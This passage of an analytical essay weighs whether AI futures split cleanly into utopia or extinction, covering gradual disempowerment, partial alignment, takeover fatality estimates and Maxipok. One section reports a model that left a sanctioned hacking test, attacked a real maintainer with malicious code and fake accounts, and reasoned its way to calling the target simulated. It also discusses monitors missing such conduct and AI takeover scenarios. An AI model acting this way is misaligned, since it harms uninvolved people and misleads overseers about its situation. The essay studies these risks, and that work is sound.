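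*AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes a very different future, this time as a recommendation. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Larsen, one of the plan's supporters, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so". By the mid-2030s in this scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work. The dilemma leaves out such a world, even though a person could spend much of their working life in it and their government would need some way to support people without paid work.

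### Gradual disempowerment

Humans could also lose their influence without any AI seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well partly because they need people to run them. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, but they also have influence because somebody has to do the work. If AI can do that work better and more cheaply, people lose that influence, and their votes and purchases may come to matter less too.

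In the economy, the change begins with wages. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and most people rely on wages to spend. A company that leaves decisions to fast, cheap AI systems will tend to beat one that insists on human approval, so even reluctant managers have to follow. Young people stop training for jobs that AI may soon take, which makes employers need AI even more. As people earn less, companies have less reason to make what people want. In one simple model, wages rise at first and collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages early on would be poor evidence against a later collapse.

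The effect on culture is harder to see. Beliefs that ruined the communities that held them have tended to die out with those communities, which limited the harm they could do. Once AI systems write, recommend and read much of the world's text, harmful ideas may be able to survive without people who hold them. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users made it famous, their posts about it entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in other companies' models.

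States need citizens to pay taxes, fight and run offices, and even a dictator needs guards who will follow orders. Governments that rely on oil revenue already have less reason to listen to the public. A government that got its revenue from AI companies and used machines as police would have even less reason to listen, and it might be able to predict and prevent protests.

Even a well-functioning state could make things worse by trying to correct a badly functioning economy. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. People can now buy what they need, but they depend on a state that no longer needs them. The companies that profit from automation can also spend some of their money lobbying against limits on it.

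Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer and healthier than we are but have little say in where the economy or the government is going. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Only absolute disempowerment looks much like the argument's bad outcome.

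A defender might reply that any permanent loss of influence is a catastrophe, however comfortable people are, and Kulveit and colleagues would more or less agree. But if the bad outcome includes billions of people who are alive and well fed, premise 3 becomes very hard to believe, because laws passed beforehand could greatly affect how well those people live and what rights they have. The scenario is also a problem for the view that only alignment research is worthwhile, because people could keep losing influence even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

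The sociological objection is that people would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that scenarios of gradual decline include only feedback that makes matters worse and show societies sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He expects strikes, political movements, differences between countries and sudden reversals. In his view, people still decide whether to use what inventors make possible.

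This is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss using the state to resist and explain how it could backfire. But they don't estimate how often it would. If Jedlička is right that futures can branch and reverse, full disempowerment is less likely than they suggest, and there are even more outcomes than the table lists.

### A severe setback

A disaster could kill much of humanity without causing extinction. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI accident that kills half the population, after which the survivors would surely want to ban the technology. Smaller accidents are more likely, though they would be less likely to persuade people to support a ban.

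They therefore consider the uncomfortable possibility that preventing a smaller disaster could lead to a larger one. Suppose that in 2030 a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city. Nobody is alarmed enough to halt development, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same safety system and destroys humanity. Losing the city might have led to a ban. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, because preventing one saves lives and may barely affect the chance of a ban. But they think people who work on safety should put more effort into turning accidents and near misses into political action.

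A setback could also come before superintelligence. Jedlička compares expectations about AI to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe their bank is failing withdraw their money and cause it to fail. If governments believe that whoever builds superintelligence will rule everyone else, they could go to war whether or not that is true. In *AI 2027*, American officials ask the Pentagon to plan attacks on Chinese data centres while superintelligence is still months away. The survivors of such a war would need food, medicine and a working government, and they might not see a superintelligence for a long time.

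### What forecasters expect

A scenario can show that an outcome is conceivable, but not that it is likely. Details can mislead, because each one makes a story easier to picture but less probable. A story with ten independent steps, each 90% likely, has only a 35% chance of coming true as written.

In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine learning researchers to estimate the probability of different long-run outcomes from AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than humans. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports median answers of 20% for an extremely good outcome, 25% for a good one, 10% for a bad one and 5% for one as bad as human extinction. The researchers therefore gave somewhat more weight to ordinary good and bad outcomes than to the two extremes.

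*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* repeated the exercise in 2023 with 2,778 researchers. About 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction. These surveys are now old, and AI researchers have no special expertise in how societies respond to technology. The five-box format may also have caused some of the spread, since people tend to put something in each box. Still, the answers look nothing like a forecast that puts all the probability on the two extremes.

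Forecasts of arrival dates vary even more, partly because people are forecasting different things. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute polled experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

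Both dates are conditional on AI reaching this milestone this century, so they leave out the chance that it won't. The milestone is also much closer to AGI than to superintelligence, and the dates don't show whether the result would be good or bad. But if the median expert is about right, people now in their thirties may be near retirement before AI reaches even that level.

The AI Futures Project expects much faster progress, and its dates have moved in both directions. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported a later forecast for superintelligence, around 2034. A few months later, in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers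 than stop using it. The project's mid-2026 forecasts are slightly earlier again, but they assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Even on that assumption, Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, gives a 20% chance that the automated coder arrives after January 2035.

### Do middle outcomes last?

Defenders of the dilemma have a good reply in the LessWrong commenter's point that the world wouldn't settle anywhere between the two extremes. A ban on powerful AI is unstable because each company or country could gain by breaking it. If a system is safe, researchers will make it more powerful, and Cappelen and colleagues argue that they will probably keep going until it is dangerous. If AI systems left peacefully for space, companies would build replacements that stayed.

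*AI 2027* illustrates the point. In the AI Futures Project's race ending, people in 2029 are comfortable and powerless, and most of them think alignment has been solved, but a year later they are dead. The rivalry between the American and Chinese systems doesn't protect anyone, because the systems prefer a deal to a war. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) calls the race ending the only realistic path in the scenario and says the slowdown ending has "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles".

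But an unstable state can last a long time. If a middling state has a 1% chance each year of ending in utopia or ruin, it has an even chance of lasting 69 years. At 10% a year, it has an even chance of lasting between six and seven. Cappelen and colleagues are concerned with survival over thousands of years, and a risk of 0.1% a year adds up to 63% over a thousand years. They could be right that oversight will eventually fail, but many generations could pass before it did. Preparation would be pointless only if the drift were fast, and these arguments don't show that it would be.

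It also matters what determines which way a middling state drifts. A ball balanced on a ridge will roll down one side or the other, but a light push can determine which. The decade of delay in *AI 2040* is unstable by design, since it ends with superintelligence, and the plan's purpose is to use that time to make a good ending more likely. If middling states are like this, preparing for them is a way to influence which of the two outcomes we get.

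Some outcomes in the table may be stable. Dictators have always had to worry about death, rebellion and disloyal generals. The AI Futures Project warns that rulers with fully loyal superintelligences could keep power without the support of the public or even their former allies. Gradual disempowerment might be just as hard to reverse, because people would have lost the means to reverse it. The instability reply is strongest against unenforced bans and stand-offs between rival systems, and weakest against rule by a few people.

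The dilemma's own premises also give people a reason to take middling futures seriously, even if they are unlikely. Aaronson and Barak thought that regulation would be largely superfluous in Singularia and that anything short of the most draconian rules might be futile in Paperclipalypse. These views are close to premises 2 and 3. They concluded that it might make sense to focus on the other worlds, where regulation could do some good. Suppose that preparing uses up 1 unit of value in every future, and that its benefit is 20 units in a middling future and zero in utopia or doom. Preparing is then worthwhile if the chance of a middling future is above 5%, however the remaining probability is split between utopia and doom.

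## Third check: can a superintelligence be partly aligned?

Developers usually get some, but not all, of what they want from the AI systems they train. If that continues, a superintelligence might respect human wishes in some situations, for some people or to some extent. The dilemma's two outcomes seem most natural if we leave out these cases and assume that a superintelligence either shares our aims or doesn't.

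That alone wouldn't refute premise 1. If we scored a system's alignment from 0 to 100, the results for humanity might improve steadily with the score, or they might stay disastrous up to 90 and then suddenly become excellent. In the second case, there would still be only two kinds of outcome, even though alignment comes in degrees.

### Four kinds of partial alignment

A system could be aligned in most situations but not all. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separates pervasive misalignment, which affects a system's behaviour generally, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in some circumstances. The company thinks its models are very unlikely to have severe pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, but it warns that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

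Such a system would mostly serve people well, so its safety would depend on how often it failed and whether anyone could undo the damage. A system that made a million important decisions a day and got 99.99% of them right would get 100 wrong every day. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025), Barak notes that modern airlines have about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but that it took 50 years to cut the death rate per kilometre by a factor of roughly 100. Aeroplanes usually crash one at a time, while a million copies of one AI system could all make the same mistake on the same day.

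A system could also be aligned to some people's wishes and not to others'. In the extreme case, a superintelligence serves a handful of rulers, and few people share in the good outcome. But a system could leave people out even if nobody seized power. Barak wants AI systems to settle unclear cases as a jury of ordinary people would, and he admits that this rules out an AI John Brown, the American who took up arms against slavery when abolitionists were a minority. A system that reflected typical opinion in 1850 would have done little to help enslaved people.

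A superintelligence could also be obedient without having good values. Barak's proposal leans this way, though he also wants AI systems to have ordinary human empathy. He would have a system follow its written rules where they are clear, and consult moral principles only where the rules have gaps. People would still write and change the rules, and their lives would go about as well as the rules allowed. Barak accepts that such a system would never act like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. A commenter on his essay points out that people can't always put what they want into words. It is much harder to tell a machine to make your life meaningful than to tell it to make you money, so a society run by obedient machines might get plenty of whatever is easy to ask for.

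Finally, a system might care about humans a little. It might take control of the world for its own purposes and still prefer, other things being equal, that people stay alive. They could live comfortably on a tiny share of the available resources, or spend their lives in a shelter on a ruined planet. Researchers have argued about this kind of partial alignment more than any other, because whether anyone survives a takeover might depend on it.

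### Why "mostly aligned" may not be enough

Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't see alignment as all-or-nothing, despite their reputation. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that designers who really knew what they were doing could build an AI with some tolerance for error, so alignment needn't be perfect for things to go very well. But they deny that a mostly aligned system would give mostly acceptable results. They argue that an AI could behave nicely 95% of the time in the near future and humanity could still end up with nothing resembling a happy ending.

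Their main reason is that tests on weak systems may not carry over to strong ones. Researchers can study a weak system safely because they can switch it off and retrain it when it misbehaves. Eventually somebody will build the first system that is too powerful to correct, and it will differ from all the earlier ones in many ways, including having options that they lacked. A bank can learn a lot about a new cashier by watching how he handles small sums, but it won't learn what he would do if he could take everything and never be caught.

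To be safe, researchers would have to identify and deal with all the important differences beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares think this would be very hard even in a mature science, and they compare today's AI research to alchemy because developers grow their systems through training without understanding what is inside them. They also say the argument doesn't depend on rapid progress, because however gradually AI improves, some system has to be the first that people can't correct. In their book's story, the AI that causes the catastrophe isn't far beyond human level.

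This is a strong argument against relying on tests. It shows that good behaviour in a weak system can't prove that a powerful one is safe. But it doesn't show that the powerful one would be dangerous, since its alignment might survive the change. To expect disaster, one also has to think that training tends to produce aims that match the intended ones only in familiar conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for this elsewhere.

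Barak, by contrast, expects the first superintelligences to be, to a significant extent, scaled-up versions of current models, so he thinks what researchers learn now will remain relevant. For the same reason, he doubts that safety methods that show no sign of success on today's models will work on later ones.

### Would slight concern for humans save us?

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares argues that an AI that didn't care about us would have good reasons to get rid of us. It could use the matter and energy we depend on, and it would have no reason to leave behind "clever antagonists" who might build a rival AI.

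Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, replied in the comments that a takeover could well kill billions of people, but he put this at "more like a 50% than a 99% chance". He pointed out that an AI would gain little by killing us. If it plans to use the resources of a large part of the universe, it might give up only between a billionth and a trillionth of them by slowing down slightly to spare humanity. A trillionth of the world's yearly economic output, which is roughly $100 trillion, is $100. Humanity spends far more than $100 a year on protecting obscure species and many other things most people hardly think about. An AI that cared about us as little as we care about those things could still choose to let us live.

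Soares replied that he thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans, but he doubted whether actual humans would benefit. People who set out to preserve nature might decide to remove the suffering from it, and end up with something quite different from what they started with. Similarly, an AI that cared slightly about humans might replace us with an improved version, which Soares counts as killing us.

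Another problem is that an AI could care slightly about our survival and still kill us. Suppose it can reach a billion galaxies and values each at 1, but values our survival at 0.5. If sparing us means giving up one galaxy, it will kill us, even though that galaxy is only a billionth of what it will own. Slight concern is enough only if the AI values its last galaxy much less than its first, or if it is willing to set aside a small share of its resources for minor wishes. Humans often behave like that, but it's unclear whether an AI would.

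Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tried to quantify this in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which he calls "pretty low-effort notes". He assumes that misaligned AI systems have taken effectively all power, and considers three ways people might then die.

The first is industrial expansion. AI systems that covered the planet in factories might boil the oceans or use up whatever people need to live. Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and take well under a billionth of the eventual resources. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AI systems would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. The motive could come from their own preferences, or from trade with others who care about us, such as aliens they expect to meet.

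He then allows a 20% chance that a slight motive isn't enough. The AI systems might be too impatient to accept even a month's delay, they might be competing with one another in an industrial race, or they might never get round to such a minor priority. That leaves 0.85 × 0.8, or about a 70% chance that slight concern exists and is enough. After allowing for stronger concern and for AI systems that don't want to expand quickly, he estimates a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

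Slight concern gives people much less protection during the takeover, because killing them might help the AI systems win or keep power. If expansion doesn't cause extinction, Greenblatt expects the takeover to kill about a quarter of the population on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. He adds a 4% chance that the AI systems cause extinction because they actively want to kill people or do something to them that amounts to killing them.

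In total, he puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average. The expected share of humanity that dies is therefore

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51,

or about four billion people.

These figures depend heavily on the 85%. A commenter on the post follows much the same reasoning but gives at most a 10–15% chance that the AI systems would care even a little, and most of that comes from possible dealings with aliens. The commenter argues that training good enough to produce real concern for humans would probably have prevented the takeover. If we replace 85% with 12%, the chance that slight concern exists and is enough drops from about 70% to about 10%. Nobody has the data to settle which number is better.

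Greenblatt doesn't think moderate disagreements about these numbers should change what people do. Survivors of a takeover would have lost control of their future, and he expects that future to be much worse than it could have been. Even on his estimates, slight concern for humans wouldn't make an AI takeover safe, but it would make it fairly likely that a takeover leaves billions of people alive but powerless. That is neither of the two outcomes the argument allows.

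### Could aligned systems contain an unaligned one?

Barak argues that a middle outcome is possible even if the dangerous system doesn't care about us. He writes that "humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence" because the damage it can do depends on how powerful it is compared with everyone else. North Korea has nuclear weapons and might have ruled the world if it had been transported 200 years into the past, but today it is poor and isolated. Similarly, if aligned systems had far more computing power than unaligned ones, they could detect most attacks and defend people against them. Barak accepts that a superintelligence that wanted to destroy humanity would succeed if there were no others to oppose it.

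One commenter objects that superintelligences might produce a century of new technology in five years, including many new weapons, and that defenders would have to counter every weapon in time. If there were 20 weapons and defenders had an independent 97% chance of stopping each, they would have only a 54% chance of stopping them all. Barak replies that he isn't promising safety, and that he has in mind a balance like the one between the United States and North Korea, not the United States and Russia.

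Another commenter doubts there would be a balance at all. AI systems are much more alike than people are because developers can copy them, and if a training method fails, it may fail in the same way for all of them. Systems from different companies would probably differ more, which gives Barak's argument some support, but companies also borrow one another's methods.

These writers agree on more than their titles suggest. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for some error, and Barak concedes that a lone hostile superintelligence would destroy humanity. They disagree mainly about whether people will still be able to correct a flawed system, or outweigh it with better ones, when its flaws become serious. Separately, Christiano and Soares disagree about whether an AI that cared slightly would care about actual people or about something that only resembles them. Premise 1 holds despite the possibility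 of partial alignment only if the pessimists are right on both points.

### What current systems show

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, unexpectedly observed partial alignment in July 2026. It was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had given the model internet access and switched off some of its safeguards. The model went outside the exercise and attacked a real software project. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who had no connection to the test, into accepting it.

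The maintainer didn't accept the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the 122 runs it reviewed, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs Mythos 5 did something that affected real people or organisations, and calls the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

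During the incident, Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the scene at AISI without internet access to find out whether this was an honest mistake. They took the model's summary of its work so far, added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was real and unrelated to the test, and let the model continue. Separately, they asked it about the maintainer from the same starting point.

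With about four added facts, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the rules, but it kept attacking even with all 16. An explicit prohibition made a great difference. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in only three of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this part of the study, including models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm a real person. The size of this mismatch between answers and behaviour depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear mismatch.

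Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was probably engaging in a form of motivated reasoning, reaching conclusions that would let it finish the task rather than ones the evidence supported. They listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave about the maintainer, and every one favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In some answers, Mythos 5 treated the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were fake, though it really was 2026. The researchers suspect that training rewarded this kind of reasoning because it helps complete tasks, but they don't have the details of Anthropic's training needed to confirm this.

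They also ran eight models through 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six did so in 8% or less. Astra's rate is hard to interpret because its written reasoning usually described the results it was getting as fabricated.

Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the models improved or just became better at recognising tests. But in a September assessment of separate incidents, Anthropic found that biased reasoning had declined across its models and suggested that updated training was responsible.

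This is good evidence that a current system can be aligned in one setting and misaligned in another. Mythos 5 could usually recognise the harm when asked about it, but this knowledge often didn't affect what it did in the middle of a long, difficult task. But all of these experiments involved hacking challenges, so they don't show how often the problem occurs elsewhere.

They don't settle how a superintelligence would behave either. Yudkowsky and Soares could point to Anthropic's admission that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". If tests can miss this much in a model people can study at leisure, they could miss more in one people can't control. Barak could point out that some models behaved far better than others, and that investigators found the fault and companies began working on it within weeks. But people had that chance because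 Mythos 5 was too weak to stop them from investigating or replacing it. The two sides disagree about whether people would have the same chance with a superintelligence.

### Preparations that gain value

If partial alignment is possible, finding out where a system's alignment fails becomes more important. The AISI study shows that asking the system isn't enough, so testers need to watch what it does during long tasks with strong temptations. Anthropic has since added a test that gives a model a hacking challenge with no permitted solution.

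Containment and monitoring become more valuable too, because a system that is only occasionally misaligned may do little damage if something reliably stops it when it is. But Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed one of the company's own incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. A better monitor would check the model's claims about its situation against independent evidence.

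Barak's argument is a reason to reserve a fixed and fairly high share of computing power for safety research and monitoring at all times, instead of waiting for an AI scientist to solve alignment later. It is also a reason to train the defending systems in different ways, so that they don't all share one flaw. For obedient systems, a great deal depends on who writes the rules, how people can change them and which jobs the law reserves for humans, and lawyers and legislators can work on these questions now.

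Alignment research that only partly succeeds may still be worthwhile even if outcomes jump from terrible to excellent at some alignment score, because nobody knows where the jump is. If it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, raising the score by five points adds five percentage points to the chance of a good outcome. A pessimist who is sure that the jump comes above 90 and that researchers will get no further than 40 would see no benefit in those five points.

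It is less clear that developers should try to give AI systems a little concern for humans as insurance against a takeover. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a takeover, and such training would reduce the expected share of people killed in a takeover from 50% to 45%. With eight billion people alive, that would save 40 million lives in expectation. But the training could also backfire. Greenblatt thinks an AI might pick up a distorted preference about humans during training, where humans are everywhere, and that this could lead it to want to do something terrible to them.

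Defences against pandemics are more likely to be useful. Greenblatt notes that rogue AI systems could kill many people in failed takeover attempts, for example by causing a pandemic, and that measures that couldn't prevent a takeover in the long run could still reduce those deaths. Stockpiles of protective equipment and faster vaccine production would help in such a pandemic, and would be just as useful in one unrelated to AI.

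## Fourth check: does every future end up either near the best or near worthless?

Rival superintelligences, rule by a few people and a comfortable life without influence are very different futures, and none is the utopia or extinction that the dilemma describes. But a defender can accept that all are possible and still say that each will be worth either nearly as much as the best future or almost nothing. Criminal trials are a bit like this, since no two are the same but nearly all end in conviction or acquittal. If futures are similar, premise 1 is still right about how much they would be worth, even though it leaves out some that could happen.

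### Bostrom's rule

The idea comes from research on existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. In 2003, Nick Bostrom argued that reducing the risk of such a catastrophe should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians who add up everyone's wellbeing, because the future could contain so many people. He later proposed that anyone trying to do good impartially should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He called this rule Maxipok.

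The rule treats all OK outcomes alike. Beckstead (2013) objected in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* that people might also improve the distant future in less drastic ways. For example, the men who wrote the US Constitution could easily have written a different one, and theirs still affects policy and is hard to change. Preventing extinction would do more good than making the future a millionth better, but Beckstead points out that the bigger problem isn't always the better one to work on, because it may be harder to solve or already have plenty of people working on it.

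Bostrom replied by email that the concept of existential risk is more useful if likely futures "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. He accepted that the concept is less useful if many futures are about equally plausible and their value varies continuously. He also thought that humanity's values and its ability to coordinate might affect the long-run outcome by degrees. His reply is much more cautious than the dilemma argument.

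### What Dichotomy claims

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) turn Bostrom's suggestion into a precise claim they call Dichotomy. It concerns how much difference intelligent life that began with humans will make to the value of the universe. According to Dichotomy, the probability distribution of this difference has two sharp peaks, one around zero and one at some high positive value, with very little probability between them. On this view, nothing we do can move the future outside these two clusters.

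Besides extinction, the near-worthless cluster could include a totalitarian world regime that never ends, or a misaligned superintelligence that takes everything but keeps some humans alive, much as we conserve giant pandas. A defender of the argument can therefore put most of the outcomes that seem to fall in the middle there.

Dichotomy implies Maxipok only if the differences within each cluster are tiny compared with the gap between them, and people can meaningfully change the probability of ending up in the lower cluster. Fatalists deny the second assumption, so Dichotomy, like the simpler two-peaked forecast, doesn't support their view.

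Dichotomy also seems implausible at first sight. A dictator with permanent control of the world could use it to do great good, great harm or anything in between. But MacAskill and Assadi think there are interesting arguments for the claim, and they examine three.

### Would surviving societies converge?

Bostrom suggested that "many sufficiently good future civilizations would over time asymptote to the optimal track", meaning they would get ever closer to it. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape. If a society good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve at least 90%, hardly any societies would end up in between.

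Economics offers a reason to expect this. Suppose that people care about their own comfort and also, at least a little, about doing good. Each extra dollar spent on comfort matters less than the one before, while each dollar spent on doing good matters about as much as the last. For example, let a person's satisfaction be

ln(*x*) + *y* / 1,000,000,

where *x* is the number of dollars they spend on themselves and *y* the number they spend on doing good. An extra dollar of comfort adds 1/*x*, which falls below one millionth once they have spent a million dollars on themselves. Everything after that goes to doing good. With a fortune of a trillion dollars, this rather selfish person would give away 99.9999% of it.

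However, people have selfish desires besides comfort, and some of them could absorb any amount of wealth. Someone might want to live for as long as physically possible, or to collect galaxies. Competition could also absorb any amount. One person who wants to be the richest alive can stop accumulating money once they are, but if a thousand people all want that title, there is no limit to what they will spend to get it.

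People who do spend their fortunes on what they think is good may also be wrong about what is good. MacAskill and Assadi imagine them building endless temples to a favourite god. A dictator could learn what is good and not care, or avoid hearing moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. Evolutionary pressures might push societies towards a single form, but that form needn't be good. People who understood those pressures could also cooperate to resist them.

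*Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, reports that MacAskill used to put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He now puts it at 5–10%. That average is compatible with Dichotomy, since it could come from a 7% chance of a perfect future and a 93% chance of a worthless one. But in that case most surviving societies would end up near worthless, which is the opposite of what the convergence argument implies.

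### Is there a limit to how good the future can be?

Perhaps near-best futures are easy to reach because there is a limit to how good any future can be. To model this, we can add up everyone's wellbeing and apply a function that always rises but never passes a ceiling, such as the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), whose ceiling is 1. Since tanh(3) is about 0.995, a civilisation with a total wellbeing of 3 would be within half a percent of the maximum, and filling the galaxy with equally happy people would hardly improve it.

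Many people's intuitions fit this picture. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who are free to do almost anything harmless, with bargaining in place of war and an Earth restored to its natural state. Most of us would choose this for certain over a 10% chance of the best possible future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. If that preference is right, common-sense utopia has more than a tenth of the value of the best future. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the intuition is mistaken.

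Using a ceiling to defend Dichotomy has several problems. The ceiling has to be low enough for most surviving societies to get close to it, but high enough that we aren't close already, since otherwise surviving would add little. A ceiling also makes the value of what we do today depend on how well ancient Egyptians or distant aliens lived, because their wellbeing affects how near the universe is to its ceiling. And if the universe contains many other civilisations, humanity can change its total wellbeing only slightly. The value curve is almost straight over such a small change, so we should act more or less as if there were no ceiling.

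We could avoid this by applying the ceiling only to the difference humanity makes, but then we have to decide how to count bad things. One option is to put goods and bads on separate curves and add the results. On MacAskill and Moorhouse's natural way of modelling this, a future isn't even mostly great if one part in 10²² of its resources goes towards something bad. MacAskill and Assadi estimate that humanity could reach roughly 10²² star systems, so using just one of them for something bad could be enough to keep the future from being mostly great.

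Suppose we instead subtract the bads from the goods before applying the curve. Very large civilisations would then nearly always be close to the ceiling or the floor, and a tiny shift in the balance could move one from worse than extinction to almost perfect. MacAskill and Moorhouse regard this as a serious problem for the view. Its outcomes do form two clusters, but the lower one is well below zero, so it isn't quite Dichotomy.

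### Futures worse than extinction

Some futures would be worse than human extinction, which is the worst outcome the dilemma includes. MacAskill and Assadi imagine one in which the resources of the whole solar system support an enormous number of beings who live very long lives in agony. They then suppose someone could use a technology that would probably make this hell ten times larger but might end civilisation painlessly before the hell began. If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, which they find fairly plausible, using the technology makes sense only if the chance of a painless end is above 90%.

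That suggests there is no limit to how bad a future can be, even if goodness is limited. We would then have no reason to expect terrible futures to cluster around one value, and making one of them somewhat less terrible would be very worthwhile. Bostrom agreed in his reply to Beckstead that making negative outcomes less likely is "obviously important".

If value has a ceiling but no floor, surviving could even be bad on average. If common-sense utopia is close to the ceiling, the worst use of all the reachable star systems would be more than 10²² times as far below zero as the best future is above it. A one in 10²² chance of that outcome would be enough to outweigh everything good. MacAskill and Assadi point out that a theory with this implication can't support Maxipok, under which we should prevent extinction, but they don't recommend extinction on these grounds.

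People who can leave a terrible situation usually do, so vast numbers of beings would probably suffer only if they couldn't leave and those in charge were cruel or indifferent. Indifference may be the greater danger. As MacAskill and Moorhouse note, tens of billions of factory-farmed animals live in misery each year, although hardly anyone wants them to suffer. People might treat digital minds the same way if they doubted that such minds could feel anything.

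Even a small chance of a terrible future can change which preparations are worthwhile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy moves two percentage points of probability from extinction, worth 0, to a good future, worth 1, and half a point from extinction to a future worth −10. The gain is 0.02 and the loss is 0.05, so the policy does net harm even though it makes extinction less likely.

### Are the best uses of resources far better than the rest?

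One can also defend Dichotomy without convergence or a ceiling. Let "valorium" be whatever produces the most value from a given amount of matter and energy. If pleasure is all that matters, it might be the kind of computer that generates the most pleasure per joule. If valorium is thousands of times better than almost anything else people are likely to make, a future without it is nearly worthless by comparison, however pleasant it seems. MacAskill and Assadi call this claim Extremity of the Best. In their precise version, likely uses of resources that do some good but fall well short of the best are, on average, less than a thousandth as valuable as the best.

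To answer this, we need to know what future people are likely to make, not what they could make by chance. Almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless, but that doesn't settle the question, because people don't arrange matter at random. General Motors makes working cars even though almost no possible arrangement of matter is a working car.

The evidence about human experience is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But people's sense of brightness, loudness and weight rises much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and there is some evidence that pleasure does too. All of this could be true if enjoyment levels off within each kind of experience while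 some kinds are far better than others. Holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, and either may be vastly better than eating ice cream.

MacAskill and Assadi also ask whether you would rather have ten years as good as the best moments of your life, or three days of the best experience physically possible followed by almost ten years that feel neither good nor bad. Three days is a bit less than a thousandth of ten years, so anyone who prefers the first option seems to think that the best possible experience isn't a thousand times better than the best of ordinary life. We may be failing to imagine it, though, since evolution had no reason to make humans capable of the greatest possible joy. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about Extremity of the Best, which seems right given how little anyone knows.

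### If different groups control different shares

Whichever defence we accept, different groups may control different parts of the future. Suppose valorium is 1,000 times as valuable as everything else people make. If groups that produce it control 40% of all resources, the future has about 40% of the maximum value, and this rises to about 41% if they control 41%. Valorium's extreme value therefore doesn't push futures into two clusters, because almost any split is possible. Individuals may also divide their wealth between good causes and selfish ones.

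Convergence has the same problem if some groups never converge. The problem is slightly smaller if value has a ceiling, because a modest share of the resources might be enough to get close to it, but only if the other groups don't use theirs to produce something terrible.

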